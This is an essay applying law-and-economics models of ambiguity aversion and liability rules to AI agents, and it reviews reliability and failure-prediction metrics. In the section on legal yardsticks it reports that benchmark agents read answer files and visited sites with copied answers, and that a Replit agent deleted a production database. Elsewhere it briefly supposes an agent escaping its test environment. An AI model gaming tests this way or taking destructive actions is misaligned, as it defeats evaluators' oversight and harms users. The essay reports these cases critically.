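In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture, whether they stand to win $100 for drawing red or for drawing black.

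No estimate of the unknown urn's contents can justify both preferences. Someone who avoids the urn when red wins seems to think it holds fewer than 50 red balls, and someone who avoids it when black wins seems to think it holds fewer than 50 black ones. These can't both be true, because the urn holds 100 balls. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. People who have it would pay something to be exposed to A rather than B.

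Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, worked out how much they would pay and what this implies for the standard of care. The model assumes that the developer and the victim both have the right average probability in mind, even if they are unsure of the true one. For a victim who may lose an amount L, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Suppose the victim knows that the probability of the loss is q. The expected loss is q × L. A risk-averse person would pay a little more than this to be rid of the risk, and for small losses the extra is about ½ × r × q(1 − q) × L². Here r measures aversion to risk, and q(1 − q) is the variance of an event that either happens or doesn't.
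2. Now suppose the victim has several possible values of q in mind, with average p and variance V. The average of q(1 − q) is p(1 − p) − V, so the average extra payment is ½ × r × [p(1 − p) − V] × L².
3. The victim also faces a gamble over which value of q is the true one. Someone who dislikes both risk and ambiguity would pay about ½ × (r + a) × V × L² to avoid it, where a measures aversion to ambiguity.
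4. Adding the two payments cancels the terms in r × V, which leaves

uncertainty premium = ½ × [r × p(1 − p) + a × V] × L².

The premium is added to the expected loss. L is only the uncompensated part of the loss, so damages reduce the victim's premium and create one for the developer who pays them.

A victim who dislikes risk but not ambiguity has a = 0, so V drops out of the formula. Ordinary risk aversion therefore gives the owner of a single consignment of goods no reason to prefer A to B. At the other extreme, someone with unlimited ambiguity aversion would follow the maximin rule and act as if the worst possible rate were the true one.

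### When more care means more uncertainty

Under negligence, a developer that meets the standard of care pays nothing, so the victims bear all the uncertainty. Franzoni would have courts set the standard that minimizes the sum of the cost of care, the expected harm and the victims' uncertainty premiums. Greater ambiguity aversion then raises the standard if and only if more care also narrows the range of probabilities that victims think possible. If more care widens that range, greater ambiguity aversion lowers the standard.

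Suppose an AI agent controls the refrigeration in a cold store, where each customer keeps $1,000 of food. The chance that a customer's food spoils in a given year is either 6% or 14%, with equal odds. The developer could add one of two safeguards. One is another AI model that reviews the agent's instructions and blocks the dangerous ones. It would cut the chance of spoilage to 1% if it worked well, but raise it to 15% if it blocked the wrong instructions. The other is a set of temperature limits that the agent can't override, which would make the chance 7% or 9%. The table uses r = 0.0002 and a = 0.002 per dollar.

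| Safeguard | Possible chances | Expected loss | Risk premium | Ambiguity premium | Total per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% or 14% | $100 | $9.00 | $1.60 | $110.60 |
| Second AI model | 1% or 15% | $80 | $7.36 | $4.90 | $92.26 |
| Fixed limits | 7% or 9% | $80 | $7.36 | $0.10 | $87.46 |

Each safeguard prevents $20 of expected harm per customer, so the two have equal value under the Hand formula. Franzoni's test also counts the premiums, which makes the second model worth $18.34 and the fixed limits worth $23.14. If either safeguard cost $19 per customer, the Hand formula would require it, but Franzoni's test would not require the second model. At $22, the Hand formula would require neither, but Franzoni's test would still require the fixed limits.

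Franzoni's *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (2015) gives a similar example from medicine, in which a new, untested treatment for a well-known disease may leave doctors less sure of the outcome than before. Increasing care can also widen uncertainty at first and then narrow it. If two equally plausible theories disagree about how much of a chemical is safe, moderate limits are safe under one theory and dangerous under the other, while very strict limits are safe under both.

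Ambiguity aversion is therefore a poor basis for a general rule that unpredictable systems need more precautions. It favours precautions that make the remaining danger easier to estimate, and it counts against using one poorly understood model to supervise another.

The effect also depends on how common failures are. In the cold store, the ambiguity premium is noticeable. But for one of agent B's tasks, p(1 − p) is about 10 in a million, while V is 81 in a trillion. A victim's aversion to ambiguity would have to be more than 120,000 times their aversion to risk for the ambiguity premium to equal the risk premium. In this model, the owner of one consignment has almost no reason to pay extra for A.

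### When every copy shares the unknown rate

The spread matters much more to someone who bears all of an agent's losses. If A's failures are independent, the number of failures in a million tasks has a variance of about 10, so its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is about 3.2.

Chance alone gives B's number of failures a variance of about 1 if B is the good version and about 19 if it is the bad one, which averages 10. The expected number of failures also depends on the version. It is 1 for the good version and 19 for the bad one, each 9 away from the average of 10, which adds 9² = 81 to the variance. The total variance is 91, and the standard deviation is about 9.5.

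The difference arises because every copy of B shares the same unknown rate. If each task instead went to a separately built agent with its own even chance of being good or bad, the good and bad agents would largely cancel out. The standard deviation would fall back to about 3.2, although the next failure would be just as hard to predict.

Insuring more tasks would help A's insurer much more than B's. Over 100 million tasks, each agent is expected to fail 1,000 times. A's standard deviation is about 32 failures, or 3% of the average, while B's is about 901, or 90%. Insurers normally rely on large numbers to steady their losses, but selling more cover on the same model does little to reduce B's kind of uncertainty.

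Franzoni's paper on uncertainty spreading has a formula for losses that tend to occur together. With n victims and a correlation of c between any two losses, the premium of a developer who must pay for all of them is

1 + (n − 1) × c

times what it would be if the losses were independent. For B, the correlation between any two tasks is only about 8 in a million. Over a million tasks, that is still enough to multiply the premium by 9.1.

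A developer or insurer that bears the total loss can therefore have good reason to worry about B even if it is not averse to ambiguity. Ordinary risk aversion is enough, because B's total loss is much more variable. Some precautions reduce that variability without changing the expected harm. Suppose a company gives half of B's tasks to another agent, built independently and with the same two possible failure rates. The expected total is still ten failures, but the standard deviation falls from 9.5 to 7.1. Under the Hand formula, this change has no value. The benefit would be smaller if both developers trained their agents on similar data and so gave them the same faults.

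The calculation also affects the choice between liability rules. Under negligence, each victim of a careful developer bears their own loss, whereas under strict liability the developer bears all the losses. Franzoni concludes that negligence spreads uncertainty better when losses are correlated and there are many victims. He finds a similar division in product law. Manufacturing defects, such as a badly fitted bolt, usually affect single items and fall under strict liability, while courts in the United States and Europe in effect apply negligence to design defects, which affect the whole product line. A fault in an AI model resembles a design defect because every copy has it.

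However, a large company can tolerate a dollar of uncertainty far more easily than a household. If aversion to uncertainty falls in proportion to wealth, a developer more than 9.1 times as rich as a typical victim is still the better party to bear B's losses over a million tasks. Over 100 million tasks, it would need to be about 811 times as rich. If the typical victim has $200,000, the developer would need to be worth about $160 million. The leading AI companies are worth at least that much, but not many start-ups are.

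### Two ways of modelling a nervous developer

Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, found that when people are unsure how likely an accident is, neither strict liability nor negligence generally produces the right amount of care, but negligence is less sensitive to this ambiguity. Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, reached a similar conclusion for accidents that victims can also help to prevent.

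In both models, people who lack confidence in a probability give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the chance of an accident is 25%. A pessimistic developer who gives 20% of the weight to the worst outcome, and the other 80% to the estimate, acts as if the chance were

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%.

An optimistic developer who gives the same 20% weight to the best outcome acts as if it were 20%. Strict liability lets developers decide how much care to take, so the pessimist takes too much and the optimist too little. Too much care may lead companies to abandon useful projects.

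Under negligence, the developer only has to decide whether to meet the court's standard. Meeting it removes all liability, which strongly appeals to a pessimist. An optimist will usually meet it too, because falling just short would mean paying for the whole loss. In a numerical example by Chakravarty and Kelsey with a 25% chance of an accident, the optimist ignores the standard only when the weight placed on the best outcome reaches about 94%.

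Franzoni's conditions often support the opposite conclusion. Strict liability is preferable if, at every level of care, the developer's combined aversion to risk and ambiguity is no greater than the victim's. A developer can meet this condition by being less averse or by having more precise estimates. Under strict liability, courts can also award slightly less than full compensation so that the two sides share the uncertainty, which makes strict liability preferable when they are equally averse. Negligence is preferable if the victims have little aversion to uncertainty, or if there are enough of them to spread the loss.

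These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Teitelbaum, like Chakravarty and Kelsey, studies how a developer's reaction to ambiguity distorts its choice of care, while Franzoni counts the reaction as a real loss and asks who would lose least by bearing it. Chakravarty and Kelsey also acknowledge that their finding about the robustness of negligence depends on their model of ambiguity and would not hold in the kind Franzoni uses. Mondello's *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories* (2013) uses yet another model and finds that developers take the same amount of care under both rules, and that neither rule produces the ideal amount.

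For AI, Franzoni's condition about precise estimates favours strict liability, because a developer usually knows more about its system than the people the system might injure. The case for negligence rests on a weaker premise, Chakravarty and Kelsey's assumption that everyone is certain what level of care the court requires. An AI developer who can't tell how much testing a jury will call reasonable doesn't know what level of care would protect it from liability, so it may test too much or too little under negligence as well.

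### An experiment with 122 participants

In *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, Pannequin and Ropaul tested both rules in a laboratory near Paris between May and September 2015. They analysed the choices of 122 people, mostly students, who each made 24 decisions about how much to spend on reducing the damage from a possible accident.

Participants began each round with 10,000 units of experimental money, worth €10. They could spend up to 1,000 units on prevention, in steps of 100. An accident would cost 10,000 units if they had spent nothing, 4,200 if they had spent 400, and 1,800 if they had spent 1,000. Under strict liability, they always paid for the damage. Under negligence, they paid nothing if they had spent at least 400. In some rounds, they could also buy insurance at a fair price.

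A draw from an urn of ten balls determined whether an accident happened. In the rounds with known odds, one ball was red and drawing it caused an accident, so the chance was 10%. In the ambiguous rounds, each participant chose blue or black, and drawing a ball of that colour caused an accident. Two of the ten balls could be both blue, both black, or one of each, so the chance was 0%, 10% or 20%.

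The researchers treated 400 as the best amount to spend. The table gives the percentage of choices that were exactly 400 and the percentage that were higher.

| Rule and odds | Exactly 400, no insurance | Above 400, no insurance | Exactly 400, insurance available | Above 400, insurance available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, known | 73.5% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 2.2% |
| Negligence, ambiguous | 76.0% | 4.1% | 69.4% | 4.4% |
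| Strict liability, known | 12.0% | 51.4% | 17.2% | 28.1% |
| Strict liability, ambiguous | 10.4% | 63.9% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Ambiguity barely changed behaviour under negligence. Under strict liability without insurance, it raised the share of people who spent more than 400 from 51.4% to 63.9%. This fits the theory that negligence is more robust to ambiguity, but people already behaved very differently under the different rules when the odds were known, which standard theory doesn't predict.

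Part of the gap comes from the design. The instructions gave participants 400 as a "critical value" under negligence, while under strict liability they had to find the best amount themselves and gained little by finding it. Spending 400 gives a total expected cost of 400 + 10% × 4,200 = 820 units, and spending 300 gives the same total, 300 + 10% × 5,200 = 820. The researchers therefore counted some equally good choices as too low. On average, spending 200 or 500 cost only 20 units more, or two cents, whereas dropping from 400 to 300 under negligence cost an extra 420 units, or 42 cents.

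The experiment provides little evidence about ambiguity-averse people, because only 10 of the 122 participants were. Sixty were neutral and 52 preferred ambiguous odds. The theory predicted that people who prefer ambiguity would spend too little under strict liability, but without insurance most of their choices were 400 or more, and few were exactly 400. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people respond to a clear threshold than that ambiguity aversion drives how much care they take.

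### When the two sides disagree about the average

These models mostly assume that everyone agrees on the average probability, but people may disagree about it for a new AI system. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, considers a developer and a victim who hold different but reasonable beliefs. Neither dislikes risk or ambiguity, so only their average probabilities matter.

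Suppose B's developer thinks there is a 10% chance that B is the bad version, while the potential victims think the chance is 90%. The developer then expects an average of 2.8 failures per million tasks, and the victims expect 17.2. The $1.2 million safeguard discussed earlier, which stops 90% of failures, pays for itself if the expected number is above about 13.3, so it is worth buying by the victims' estimate but not by the developer's.

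Franzoni argues that a negligence standard should follow the victims' beliefs about the risk, because they bear the loss if the developer meets the standard. Under strict liability, the developer acts on its own beliefs. When the developer is more optimistic than the victims, Franzoni favours strict liability with damages above the actual harm. The victims value the promise of high damages because they expect accidents, and the developer expects the promise to cost little because it thinks accidents are less likely.

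In this example, damages would need to be about 4.8 times the harm for the developer to buy the safeguard. Franzoni accepts that very large awards can push spending on care beyond what even the most favourable view of the precautions justifies. There is also a legal difficulty, because American courts ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and a victim's greater pessimism doesn't ordinarily change the answer.

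### Whether courts should honour the aversion

Franzoni regards ambiguity aversion as a rational response to estimates that may be unreliable. Ellsberg had similarly observed that people who prefer to bet on the urn with known odds generally don't think they've made a mistake, even after someone explains the inconsistency in their choices. If living with an unknown danger makes people worse off, a court that ignores this leaves out part of the loss. Courts already award damages for other subjective losses, such as the loss of a limb.

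Chakravarty and Kelsey separate the physical damage that one person does to another from the distress of facing unknown odds. They think the law clearly should control the damage, but expect controlling the distress to be more controversial. They also suggest that a court might reasonably hold itself to a higher standard of rationality than the parties, partly because it may have records of similar accidents.

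Adding up each person's aversion to ambiguity can also count uncertainty that society as a whole doesn't face. Suppose an agent has a fault that affects either left-handed or right-handed users, but nobody knows which. Half of the users are in each group, and the affected group suffers 20 failures per million tasks while the other suffers none. Each user faces an unknown rate, but the overall rate is certain to be 10. If a court added an ambiguity premium for every user, it would make the developer pay to reduce uncertainty about an overall rate that is already known. The users might reply that each of them still doesn't know their own rate.

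A court that took account of people's aversion to ambiguity would also have to take account of any preference for it. In studies that Chakravarty and Kelsey cite, people most often prefer ambiguous odds when they face losses and when the event is very unlikely. Accidents usually have both features. For victims with that preference, a is negative in Franzoni's formula, so precautions that narrow the uncertainty would be worth less and the standard of care for agent B could fall. It would be odd to give bystanders less protection because they prefer ambiguous odds.

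Existing law does not clearly recognise ambiguity aversion either. The Restatement (Third), in a comment that Franzoni quotes, notes that caution may favour calling a chemical toxic while scientists still disagree, because the harm from wrongly calling it safe may be far greater than the benefit lost by wrongly banning it. A calculation of expected harm already includes that difference.

A jury would also need a figure for a. Economists have estimated ordinary risk aversion from the car insurance households buy, but people's responses to unknown odds vary widely, and a developer couldn't know in advance which figure a jury would choose. Counting the measurable consequences of a wide spread, such as losses large enough to bankrupt the developer and leave victims unpaid, is easier to justify. Courts can consider these without deciding whether Ellsberg's subjects were rational.

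## Measuring unpredictability in behaviour that tests can observe

People's aversion to unknown odds is hard to measure, but anyone with access to an AI agent can run it repeatedly and record what it does. Researchers have turned such records into scores that a lawyer could show to a jury or a legislature could write into a rule. A score suits those purposes if it meets three conditions:

- Another laboratory can repeat the measurement and get much the same result.
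- A developer can't improve the score without improving the system.
- Systems with worse scores injure people more often or more seriously.

No existing measure clearly meets all three. Rabanser and colleagues defined the broadest set, with twelve metrics: four for consistency, three for robustness to changed conditions, three for predictability and two for safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

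### Repeating the task and changing the conditions

The main consistency metric depends on p, the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score is 0.8² = 0.64 at a success rate of either 90% or 10%.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. The first always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1 for consistency. The second has a 60% chance of completing each task, so it scores 0.2² = 0.04. The first agent's developer can find the 40 bad tasks and block them, but the second agent's developer can't, because that agent could fail any task.

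Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scored the 15 agents between 0.55 and 0.87. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The agents also tended to take similar types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Consistency is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeded at 16.7% of tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of ten others because it failed so regularly. It also broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, the highest rate among the 15 agents.

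The score also depends on the number of attempts. If every outcome were a coin toss, an agent would still score about 0.2 on average over five attempts, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. Over 50 attempts, it would score about 0.02. A rule that used this metric would have to fix the number of attempts.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally but 60% when users reword their requests, it scores 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Most agents scored high when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats. Scores varied more when the wording changed, from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that completes 20% of tasks under any wording scores 1, so this metric also has to be read alongside accuracy.

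### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. They used the ratings in three ways.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The researchers grouped tasks by confidence, measured the gap in each group, and subtracted the average gap from 1. If an agent claims 90% confidence on a group of tasks and succeeds at 55% of them, the gap is 0.35.

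Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent whose ratings carry no information scores 0.5.

The Brier score combines the two. With c as the stated confidence and y as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure,

Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)².

(Statisticians usually leave out the subtraction, so lower is better.) The table shows three imaginary agents that each complete 70 of 100 tasks.

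| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 99% on every task | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 95% on its successes, 30% on its failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated but does not help users decide which answers to check. The last agent is less well calibrated but far more useful. A developer could therefore get an excellent calibration score by training an agent to state its average success rate every time. The Brier score is harder to exploit this way, because an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability for each task.

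Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved in customer service, but on GAIA it has stagnated and, in some of the newest models, fallen. The most accurate agent in the tracker completed 80.0% of tasks, but its discrimination was 0.54, tied for the lowest of the 15, which means its confidence was barely better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

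These scores are limited as evidence about injury because agents gave their ratings after they had finished. A rating at that point helps a user decide whether to trust an answer, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The safety score has the same structure as expected harm in the Hand formula:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

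The researchers weighted low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 20% of tasks scores 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95, the same as an agent that commits high-severity violations in 5% of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score to get an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters, and instead treat it as a separate constraint that a good average can't offset. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the three averaged measures and does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

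The safety score is a crude estimate of harm. Its weights cannot exceed 1, so deleting one customer's booking and deleting an entire database could count equally. A court applying the Hand formula would need to know the size of each loss.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The tracker's most accurate agent succeeds nearly five times as often as the least accurate one, but their reliability scores are much closer, at 0.85 and 0.69. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

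The size of the lag depends on how the researchers built the scale. The least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness, mainly because changed conditions could hardly make it worse, so its overall score starts high and has little room to rise. The early figures also changed. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that reliability had improved at half the rate of accuracy on GAIA, the general benchmark, and at one-seventh of the rate in customer service. The final paper reports the opposite pattern, with moderate reliability gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA.

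In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, which they think means 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised high-stakes work.

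### Erratic errors and steady ones

Two agents can make equally large errors for different reasons. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the reasons with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose an agent should keep a cold store at 4°C. If it always chooses 7°C, its bias is 3 and its variance is 0, so its error is 9 and its error-incoherence is 0%. If it chooses 1°C half the time and 7°C the other half, its average is right but its variance is 9, so its error is still 9 and its error-incoherence is 100%.

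The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Error-incoherence changed with three things:

- Length of reasoning: The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This also held within a single question. When the researchers compared a model's longer attempts with its shorter ones, accuracy was similar but the errors in the longer attempts were more incoherent.
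- Task difficulty: Harder questions tended to produce longer reasoning and more incoherent errors.
- Model size: Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but stayed as incoherent or became more so on the hardest ones, although that last trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

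Hägele and colleagues compare highly incoherent failures to industrial accidents. An agent running a chemical plant might usually open the right valve but occasionally open a wrong one for no identifiable purpose. Low incoherence can indicate a more worrying kind of system, one that competently and consistently pursues the wrong goal. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause erratic accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

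That conclusion goes further than the experiments support. The tasks had known right answers, and the researchers didn't think the models had been trained towards the wrong objective. They accept that if developers specify the wrong objective, steady bias could come to dominate as models improve. The result also depends on whether an engineer compares the agent's actions or where it ends up. An agent that escapes from its test environment by a different route each time is erratic in its actions but reaches the same outcome.

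Low incoherence doesn't prove that a system has a wrong goal. An agent that always mishandles invoices dated 29 February has an error-incoherence of 0 on those invoices, but the cause may be a simple calendar mistake.

Error-incoherence also doesn't measure how much harm a system does, because it is the share of error due to variance, not the amount of error. If retraining cuts an agent's squared bias from 9 to 1 and leaves its variance at 3, total error falls from 12 to 4, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 75%. A rule that required more care as error-incoherence rose would penalise the developer for reducing the agent's error.

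The measure is more useful for choosing a precaution. One correction could fix the agent that always chooses 7°C, while a developer can reduce erratic errors by combining several attempts. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. Combining attempts works for advice or a draft, but usually not for an action such as a payment, which an agent can't repeat and average.

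### Forecasting success from outside

Someone other than the agent may be able to predict when it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve within given limits on data and computing power. The loss can be the squared error used in the Brier score.

Suppose a self-driving car completes 70% of its trips, and a predictor knows only that average. Its best forecast is 70% for every trip, with an average loss of

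0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21.

If the car fails on every foggy trip and on no others, a predictor that uses the weather has a loss of 0. If it fails purely by chance, no predictor can have a loss below 0.21.

The same paper proposes a "validity envelope", the conditions in which a system is predicted to work well enough and the predictions are accurate enough to rely on. For the car that fails in fog, this would be clear weather. A developer that knows the envelope can restrict the system to it, so outside prediction is more directly relevant to reasonable care than a general score for erratic behaviour.

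Several recent studies have built such predictors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) bases its predictor on ratings of the demands each task makes. On unfamiliar tasks, it achieved a discrimination of 0.81 and an average calibration gap of only 0.02. A predictor that used average accuracy alone scored 0.5 for discrimination, no better than chance. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, predict success on programming tasks from information such as the problem statement, the test cases and the correct solution. Their method reached 0.841 on tasks it hadn't seen. It reached 0.786 using only the problem statement, which is closer to what a developer has before an agent starts work.

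Asking the model itself seems to work less well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable. It also found that success at one prediction task often didn't carry over to another using the same dataset. A developer that tested a medical model on one diagnosis would have weak grounds for trusting it on another.

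*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows, with results from 497 agents on 17 benchmarks, that high discrimination scores can be misleading. A predictor that treated every task as equally difficult still scored 0.715, because it distinguished stronger agents from weaker ones. When the paper's own method ranked tasks by difficulty, the correlation with the actual ranking was 0.399, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On benchmarks that were new to the method, the correlation fell to 0.225.

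Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found a related problem in systems that monitor an agent and try to predict failure. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, succeeding nine times at one and once at the other. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's average failure rate scores 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same rating.

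The researchers then compared successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task. Early in an attempt, the monitoring systems scored only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal grew stronger later and was clearer for weaker agents. Stopping attempts early to save computing costs was worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. The threshold would be different for preventing injuries, since it may be worth stopping a few harmless attempts to stop a dangerous one.

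Outsiders can therefore often tell which tasks are risky, but they can't yet tell early in an attempt whether it will go wrong. It would be reasonable to expect a developer to keep its agent away from a kind of task it usually fails, but much harder to blame the developer for not stopping one bad attempt in its first few steps.

### The measures as legal yardsticks

The table judges each measure by the three conditions.

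| Measure | Can another laboratory repeat it? | How could a developer game it? | Does it track injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Yes, with the same tasks, settings and number of attempts | Make the agent refuse every difficult task | No |
| Robustness | Yes, if the laboratories share the changed conditions | Train on the reworded requests | Only where changed conditions cause harm |
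| Calibration | Yes | State the average success rate every time | No |
| Brier score | Yes | Choose easy tasks | Only if failures cause injury |
| Safety score | Partly, because a model judges the violations | Choose lenient rules | Most closely, but without the size of losses |
| Error-incoherence | Yes, where there is a known right answer | Add steady errors | No |
| Outside prediction | Partly, because the result depends on the predictor | Mix very easy tasks with very hard ones | Only if it predicts harmful failures |

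Even the repeatable measures need careful checking. In the preprint of Rabanser and colleagues' paper, the consistency formula mistakenly scored a task 0 unless all five attempts had the same outcome, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. An expert witness who had relied on the preprint would have given the court the wrong figures. Four outside readers noticed the error independently, which is a good reason to require developers to publish their formulas and code.

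The agents could also find the answers to the test. Researchers at Princeton University report that the GAIA answers were in a folder the agents could read, that file names revealed which benchmark they were taking, and that agents often went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The researchers fixed all three problems for the final version. A laboratory that repeated the test without these fixes might get better scores from the same agents.

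For the safety score, the researchers used another AI model, GPT-4o, to decide whether an agent had broken a rule and how seriously. A defendant could reasonably ask how often GPT-4o was wrong. Human reviewers could check a sample of its decisions, but they would have to agree on what counts as a violation.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for the group's metrics without fixing the underlying failures. This would be harder if an independent tester kept the tasks secret and changed them regularly. The group has also offered its metrics to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in a submission from Princeton University. A common standard would make scores from different developers easier to compare, but it would also give every developer the same target to train for.

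The weakest part of the case for using these measures is the evidence linking them to injury. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of three known failures, including one in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. But they worked backwards from the incidents. To show that a score predicts injury, researchers would have to score many systems before release and then compare the scores with the harm each system did.

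That comparison needs better records than most companies publish. To turn incident counts into rates, researchers need to know how much people used each system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests measuring use in units such as miles, hours or actions. It adds that any claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact system the company released.

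For now, the measures are better suited to individual lawsuits than to a general ranking of AI systems. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels a patient's operation, and the patient's lawyer shows that it does so again in two of five repeats of the same request. That is good evidence that the developer could have found the problem with a few tests. The lawyer could also test the agent with and without a safeguard to estimate how much harm the safeguard would have prevented. A court can compare that estimate with the safeguard's cost without deciding how unpredictable the agent is overall.

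None of these tests would reveal the difference between agents A and B. Five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 attempts. Even if B is the bad version, with 19 failures per million tasks, it has about a 98% chance of completing all 825 without a failure, so A and B would probably both receive perfect scores for consistency.

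## Estimating failures that tests have not shown

B's 825 clean attempts are strong evidence that it fails less often than one task in 50, because an agent with that failure rate would almost never get through so many without a mistake. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on an agent's likely failure rate after any number of clean tests.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the highest p still compatible with a clean run. By convention, statisticians draw the line where a clean run would have had a 5% chance:

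1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 825 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3,600 per million tasks. After 3,000 such trials it is 1,000 per million, so an agent that never failed in testing could still fail that often in use. Bringing the bound down to agent A's rate of 10 per million would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

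Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. If a side effect never appears in a trial, they set the upper limit on its frequency at three divided by the number of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators also want companies to apply the rule to some side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale, which can make those effects look more common than they are. For example, if the company had studied 3,000 people, a reaction that affects one patient in 100,000 would get a limit of one in 1,000.

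A court that put this upper bound into the Hand formula would therefore get the largest expected harm consistent with the test results, which may be far above the actual figure.

The value of a clean record also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. A laboratory that checks only whether an agent finished its task will record no failure when the agent deletes someone else's files along the way.

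### Driverless miles, then and now

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra points out in a RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. But all of those cars would be on the road before anyone had shown they were safe.

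The test would also fail many fleets that are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe would have only a 5% chance of passing, and one that killed half as many people would have about a 22% chance. A test that allows some deaths requires much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

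Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and, at its usual pace, would have reached 275 million in early July. That distance alone doesn't show that it has passed the 2016 test, because the company publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about them.

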